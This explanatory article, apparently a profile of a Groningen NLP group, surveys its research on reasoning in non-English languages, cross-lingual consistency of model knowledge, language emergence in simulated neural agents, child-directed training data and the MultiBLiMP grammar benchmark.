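| Skywork-OR1 | GPQA | 33% → 95% | 54% → 40% |
| Skywork-OR1 | MGSM | 83% → 99% | 75% → 72% |

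The loss of accuracy was large on hard questions, and further training didn't remove it. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on just 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in Thai or Telugu almost every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell, and training on 250 solutions recovered little of the loss.

The models date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The larger DeepSeek model lost no accuracy on school mathematics, so today's models may lose less when reasoning in Thai, at least on problems they find easy. Qi and colleagues did not test whether users trust or check the reasoning more when it is in their language, or whether the model's answer depends on the written reasoning. If it doesn't, a Thai reader gets a less accurate answer with a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect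 how the model reached it.

### Does a model know the same things in every language?

The first paper of Qi's doctorate asked whether a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "Steve Jobs worked for" and about ten possible endings to rank. Their measure, RankC, compares the rankings in two languages. For a question with *N* candidates, it is

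Σⱼ *w*ⱼ · P@*j*, with *w*ⱼ = e^(*N*−*j*) / Σₖ e^(*N*−*k*),

where P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two languages have in common. The weights make the top of the ranking count most.

Suppose a model ranks three candidates in the order Apple, Google, Microsoft in English, but Google, Apple, Microsoft in Hungarian. The overlap is 0 for first place and 1 for both the top two and the top three. With three candidates the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.33. RankC is the average score over all questions. Agreement raises it even when both languages give the same wrong answer, so RankC measures consistency separately from accuracy.

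Consistency was low in all three kinds of model they tested, and lowest, at 25%, in BLOOM-3b. For example, when asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered London in Russian but Moscow in Ukrainian. Making BLOOM about five times larger raised accuracy from 21% to 26% but consistency by only 2 percentage points. The best predictor of consistency between two languages was how many word pieces they share, which mattered more than whether they are related.

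The team concluded that facts may pass between languages mainly through shared word pieces, but a small experiment of theirs suggests that sharing these pieces is not enough. They altered BLOOM-3b so that, in English, it would say that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. The false fact also replaced the true one in Spanish and Vietnamese, which are highly consistent with English, but not in Hungarian or Greek, even though the team had chosen facts whose names consist of the same pieces in all five languages.

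Three years later, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, tried to repair the problem. Tianyu Liu of ETH Zürich and Qi led the study together. They call a model consistent if translating a question, answering it in the other language and translating the answer back gives the same probabilities as answering directly. Their training method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), steers the model towards

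new(*y*) ∝ own(*y*) × other(*y*)^β,

where own(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* in the language of the question, other(*y*) is its probability in the other language, and β sets how much the other language counts.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in English, but 0.4 and 0.6 in Swahili. With β = 1, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, which become 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling. A is now the more probable answer in both languages. The method doesn't require the correct answer as input. It improves accuracy because models tend to be more certain when they are right, so the language in which the model has better knowledge usually determines the shared answer.

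Across nine models and 26 languages, DCO made answers more consistent and usually more accurate in languages other than English. When English and Swahili influenced each other equally, accuracy rose 2.3 points in Swahili but fell 4.8 points in English. When the team let English influence Swahili far more than the reverse, accuracy rose 4.2 points in Swahili and held steady in English.

It is less clear how well the repair generalizes. After Liu and colleagues trained a model on 390 high-school microeconomics questions, it was about 11 points more consistent in other subjects, but all the subjects came from one multiple-choice test. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (September 2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues compared DCO with three rival methods. DCO was the most dependable, but training on the unfinished sentences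 barely helped on the multiple-choice test, and training on a different multiple-choice test helped by only 4 to 7 points. DCO seems to teach a model to rank answers alike across languages in a familiar format more than it connects what the model knows in each language.

Consistency isn't always desirable either. Whether to tip in a restaurant has different answers in English and Japanese, and Liu and colleagues, including Bisazza, warned that strict consistency could erase such differences. Qi and colleagues tested this in their 2026 comparison and found no systematic harm when the model chose from a list. When it answered freely about everyday life, its accuracy outside English fell somewhat more often than it rose, with drops of up to 4.3 points.

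### When to trust an attribution

One rival method in that comparison made the model Aya 26.5 points more consistent on the multiple-choice test but 27 points less accurate, because Aya began to choose nearly the same letter for every question. The reliability measure for speech has the same weakness, since a method that always highlighted the start of a recording would score perfectly without explaining anything.

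An attribution is more trustworthy when it comes from removing something the answer could depend on, such as a whole word of a command or the retrieved documents, and recording what changes. MIRAGE does this in its first step. Its second step, which picks the document, relies on sensitivity to small changes, much like the saliency scores that varied so much in speech. Text is an easier case because its smallest units are words or parts of words, but Qi and colleagues did not retrain the model to check whether the citations stayed the same.

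A more direct check would be to remove the cited document and see whether the answer's probability falls. The team judged it unfeasible to remove every combination of pieces of the context for long texts. Removing whole documents is manageable, since each long answer drew on only five documents, which makes 32 combinations.

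## Language learning in children, simulated speakers and language models

DCO raised a model's accuracy in Swahili by drawing on what the model had learned from English. In her own grant project, Bisazza is looking for a solution that doesn't rely on English. Children learn to speak from far less language than a model needs, and she hopes that understanding how they do it will help improve models for languages with little text.

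In 2023, NWO awarded her 800,000 euros for this Vidi project, "Polyglot Machines". According to the University of Groningen's *Training language computers like children learn a language* (2024), recent progress in language technology has mostly benefited languages that are common online, such as English and French. Models have more trouble with languages that have little digital text or many complex word forms, such as Russian and Turkish in the latter case. When Bisazza advertised the project's doctoral position in early 2024, she planned to train models on artificial languages of different types and test which features of child-directed language, the speech that adults address to young children, help models learn word forms. She also suggested finding better ways to split words into pieces and using existing dictionaries.

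Bisazza described a similar imbalance in her best-documented public remarks on AI, at "An evening with ChatGPT", which GroNLP organised in Groningen. She said that ChatGPT was not neutral. According to the university newspaper UKrant, she warned that a model that takes on prejudices about race, religion or sexual orientation will produce prejudiced information. She added that ChatGPT's output "only portrays a single view", with some cultures overrepresented and English as the main language. She also contrasted ChatGPT, which creates its own content, with Google, which suggests existing content.

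UKrant's article is undated, but the event most likely took place in early 2023, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and Bisazza, who is identified in the article as an assistant professor, was an associate professor by March 2024. In May 2025 she and Sarti discussed AI and their research group on Groningen's OOG Radio, and a month later she spoke at a symposium in Barcelona. InCLow lists both appearances but not the opinions she expressed.

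### Speakers made of neural networks

Languages with flexible word order, such as Russian and Turkish, tend to use case marking to show who did what to whom. English and Chinese have stricter word order and little or no case marking. One explanation for this trade-off is that speakers want to be understood without unnecessary effort. In 2017 Maryia Fedzechkina, Elissa Newport and Florian Jaeger found a similar pattern in people who spent three days learning an invented language. Learners of a language with flexible order used case markers more often than learners of one with fixed order.

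Earlier simulations with neural networks had failed to reproduce the trade-off. *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) tested whether the networks needed pressure to communicate successfully. Its framework, NeLLCom, pairs a speaker network that turns meanings into sentences with a listener network that turns sentences back into meanings. Each meaning combines one of eight actions with two different characters from a set of ten, one who does the action and one it is done to, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 meanings.

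| Language | Word order | Sentences for "Tom chases Jerry" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Always subject, object, verb | Tom Jerry chase; Tom Jerry mk chase |
| Flexible order | Subject first in half of sentences, object first in the other half | Tom Jerry chase; Tom Jerry mk chase; Jerry Tom chase; Jerry mk Tom chase |

In both languages, the marker "mk" follows the object in two thirds of sentences. The marker is redundant when the word order is fixed, but when the order is flexible, "Tom Jerry chase" without it could mean either that Tom chases Jerry or that Jerry chases Tom.

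The agents first learned one of the languages from examples and reproduced its mixture of orders and markers almost exactly. Listeners were right only 38.7% of the time on new meanings in the flexible language. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the language's ambiguity, but that can explain only part of it. A listener who knew the language perfectly would understand every marked sentence and guess half of the unmarked ones correctly, for an accuracy of 83%. The agents evidently also had trouble with new combinations of characters and actions.

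Next the agents communicated. The speaker received a meaning and produced a sentence *u*, the listener guessed the meaning, and both received the reward

*r* = log P(action | *u*) + log P(doer | *u*) + log P(receiver | *u*),

where each P is the probability that the listener gave to the correct answer. Suppose the listener is certain of the action in "Tom Jerry chase" but gives each role a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the reward is −1.39. If "mk" raises both probabilities to 0.95, the reward is −0.10, so training favours the marked sentence. Nothing in the formula rewards short sentences.

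In the fixed-order language, the agents nevertheless dropped more and more markers, and 17 of the 20 pairs ended up with shorter sentences. 14 of the 20 human learners had done the same. In the flexible language, marking fell only to about 55%, and the agents began putting the object first about twice as often as the subject. Success on new meanings rose to 61.5%.

The trade-off appeared among the agents, though not quite as it had in people. Most people had kept both orders and used markers more systematically, while most agents settled on a preferred order. One pair fixed the order and marked nearly every object, which was clear but took 3.91 words per sentence, compared with 3.67 in the original language. Another dropped most markers without settling on an order, which shortened sentences to 3.19 words but left many ambiguous. Only one pair was both clear and brief. It used most of its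 markers with its less common order, as several people had done. Communication also collapsed in most pairs late in training, which Lian and colleagues attribute to the learning algorithm.

### From pairs to groups, and from grammar to colour

In the original framework, an agent could speak or listen but not both. *NeLLCom-X* (Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza, 2024) gave each agent both abilities and let agents talk in groups. Agents that had learned different languages quickly adapted to each other, and larger groups developed less redundant languages. *Simulating the Emergence of Differential Case Marking with Communicating Neural-Network Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2025) applied the framework to languages that mark some objects but not others. That December, Lian defended her thesis, *Emergence of Linguistic Universals in Neural Agents*.

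Yuqing Zhang led the work on vocabulary. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), she and her colleagues trained agents on colour names that English speakers had chosen, then had them play a game in which a speaker names one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. "Green" works if the other two are red and blue, but a more specific word may be needed if one of the others is also green. Agents that saw all three colours during training learned to adapt their words this way.

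But playing the game distorted the colour categories. Human categories are typically convex, which means that any shade between two greens is also green. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, measured convexity as

(1/*T*) Σ |*c*ᵢ| / |hull(*c*ᵢ)|,

where *T* is the number of colour terms, *c*ᵢ is the region that a term covers and hull(*c*ᵢ) is the smallest convex region around it. A term that fills 30% of its hull scores 0.30.

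Fixed pairs might be developing private conventions, so the team had each speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners in turn. They also repeated rare colour terms in the training data until each had 100 or 200 examples.

| Listeners | Examples of rare terms | Colour terms used | Informativeness | Convexity | Drift from human meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not increased | 31.8 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
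| 1 | 200 | 42.6 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| 30 | Not increased | 21.7 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 100 | 29.7 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| Human data | – | 49.0 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 30 listeners with 100 examples of rare terms gave the most human-like vocabulary overall, but the figures only partly support this. One listener with 200 examples came closer to the human data in number of terms and informativeness (how narrow a range of shades the chosen words cover), and drifted less. Having many listeners helped mainly with convexity, where the agents overshot the human value.

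A later simulation complicates the 2023 result. People tend to keep grammatically linked words close together. This favours putting short phrases before long ones after an English verb, but long phrases first in Japanese, where the verb comes last. Zhang, Verhoef and colleagues (2026) found in *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* that the need to be understood was not enough to produce this tendency in simulated speakers. The agents either settled on one order or put short phrases first even where that lengthened the links. They consistently favoured short links only when the listener had to interpret the sentence as it unfolded, as people do.

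It is uncertain how far these results apply to people or to current language models. The agents cannot see or hear, and they are small networks with older, simpler designs than the transformers used in today's models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which transformers that had already learned from real text showed no preference for short links when producing an artificial language. They chose untrained networks because a model trained on human text might have picked up human preferences from it. This is a good reason, but the simulations can only show that a pressure is enough to produce a pattern in these networks, and people may have arrived at the same pattern for other reasons.

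### Is speech to children better training data?

In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small model, BabyBERTa, on 5 million words of speech to children. It learned grammar about as well as a model trained on 30 billion words of adult text. This suggested that child-directed language might be unusually good training material, which would be important for languages with little text.

In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more widely. They trained some models from scratch on transcripts of adults talking to children, and others on the same amount of Wikipedia text (4.3 million words in English, 2.3 million in French and 3.8 million in German). Some models learned to predict the next word, and others to fill in missing words, as BabyBERTa had.

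The tests used minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one detail and only one is grammatical. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP and Zorro cover many English constructions, and CLAMS covers subject-verb agreement.

| Test | Next word, child-directed | Next word, Wikipedia | Missing words, child-directed | Missing words, Wikipedia |
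|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| CLAMS, English | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| CLAMS, French | 64% | 80% | 59% | 69% |
| CLAMS, German | 69% | 81% | 70% | 75% |

Child-directed language gave better results in one of ten comparisons. Part of that advantage came from test items with questions, and questions make up 40% of the English child-directed data.

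A model might also score badly just because the test words were rare in its training text. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new agreement test, FIT-CLAMS, from common and rare words that both kinds of model had seen. The Wikipedia models still scored higher in all three languages. Their advantage was 8 to 10 percentage points even on the version with words chosen by their frequency in speech to children.

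The team suspects that speech to children is so repetitive that a model can memorise phrases instead of learning rules. The evidence for this is weak. Models whose choices depended more on word frequency tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.34 and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). Another possible explanation is sentence length, since Wikipedia's English sentences are about four times as long as those in the speech to children and may give models more practice with complicated agreement.

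The results are only weak evidence about whether such speech helps children. Padovani and colleagues point out that their models learned without interaction, feedback or any need to communicate, and they think child-directed language may be more useful in training that includes these. Dialogue alone doesn't seem to be enough, judging by the title of another paper that InCLow lists with Padovani and Bisazza among its authors, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*.

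Earlier research had suggested that speech to children lets a learner work out what verbs mean without much grammar. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained models on speech to children, conversations between adults, Wikipedia, or a British collection of mostly books, periodicals and television news. They trained further models on damaged versions of each, with either the words of every sentence shuffled or many of the words around the verb replaced. In the test, a model had to score "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" higher than the same sentence with "try" instead of "sit".

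In all four kinds of text, shuffling did more harm than replacing words, so word order mattered for learning verbs. The score of the model trained on speech to children fell from 92.9% to about 80%. The drop was about the same for adult conversation, 1.2 points larger for Wikipedia and 3.2 points larger for the British collection. The team concludes that the advantage may apply to spoken language in general, not only to speech to children.

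The differences are small. All the test sentences had 10 to 30 words, while the average sentence addressed to a child had fewer than five, so the test leaves out most of what is typical of such speech. Padovani and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling is a crude way to remove grammar and that English may be a special case because it relies so much on word order. The second limitation matters for Polyglot Machines, which mainly targets languages that rely on word forms. BabyBabelLM, a multilingual collection led by Jumelet that models the language a person encounters from birth until they have acquired a language, should make it easier to repeat these experiments in other languages.

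### Testing grammar in 101 languages

Researchers have usually written minimal pairs by hand or from templates, one language at a time. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, automated the work and produced 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. All of them test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject in number, person or gender. One French pair is:

- L'argent qui devait financer le film n'est jamais **arrivé**.
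- L'argent qui devait financer le film n'est jamais **arrivée**.

The sentence means "The money that was supposed to finance the film never arrived". *Argent* is masculine, so the feminine *arrivée* is wrong.

The program starts from Universal Dependencies, a collection of real sentences in which linguists have labeled the grammar, and finds a subject and its verb. It then checks whether the language requires agreement by calculating

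P(verb has feature *x* | subject has feature *x*, word order).

For plural subjects that come before the verb, the result is 0.989 in Dutch but 0.161 in Turkish, where a plural subject usually takes a singular verb. The program discards the Turkish plural cases because both versions of the sentence would be correct. Where agreement is or may be required, it looks up a conflicting form of the verb and swaps it in. Finally, it keeps at most 100 pairs of each type, balancing common with rare words and easy with hard sentences.

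The team tested 42 multilingual models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The largest Llama and Gemma models tied for the highest average, 90.2%. They scored about 98% on the tenth of languages most common on the web, but 81.1% and 78.3% on the least common 60%. Further training as a chatbot lowered scores by about three points.

For comparison, the team ran Goldfish, a family of models with at most 500 million parameters, each trained on no more than a gigabyte of text in a single language. Goldfish covers 70 of the 101 languages and performed significantly better than every large model in 14 of them.

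| Language | Pairs | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Sami | 2,536 | 71.7% | 72.5% | 96.9% |
| Wolof | 705 | 86.1% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| Erzya | 464 | 56.9% | 52.6% | 73.7% |
| Faroese | 232 | 88.4% | 94.8% | 99.6% |

Jumelet and colleagues suggest that speakers of poorly served languages may gain more from regional models than from a huge multilingual model in which their language has a small share. The case is strong for grammar, at least where about a gigabyte of text exists. But grammatical agreement is a narrow skill, and a small model that conjugates Northern Sami verbs correctly may still be of little use for answering questions.

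Some scores for rare languages are also unreliable. MultiBLiMP has only 12 pairs in Warlpiri and nine in Tupinambá. None of the large models in the published table got more than one of the nine Tupinambá pairs right. This is much worse than guessing and suggests a problem with the pairs. Jumelet and colleagues say that checking every language by hand would cost too much, so they checked samples and corrected individual languages when experts sent feedback.

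Other researchers have found MultiBLiMP too easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it "fairly simple", because Goldfish averages 95.8% on European languages. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests words like "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation or a question nearby. Six of the models from the MultiBLiMP study scored lower on this test in several languages, averaging 66.7% in Icelandic, compared with 86.4% on MultiBLiMP, and 87.5% in Greek, compared with 98.6%. Jumelet and colleagues see MultiBLiMP as complementing deeper tests of single languages and plan to add other constructions to it. Ezgi Başar led the work on one such single-language test, TurBLiMP, the first collection of minimal pairs for Turkish.

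Newer models have probably raised the scores, and the test was already nearly useless for ranking models in English, where most leading models scored above 98%. The gap between common and rare languages will likely last longer because it follows the amount of text available, though that doesn't fully explain it. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), Vitalii Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza compared two translation models across 7 source and 124 target languages. They found that structural features of the target language helped predict translation quality even after they allowed for differences in data.
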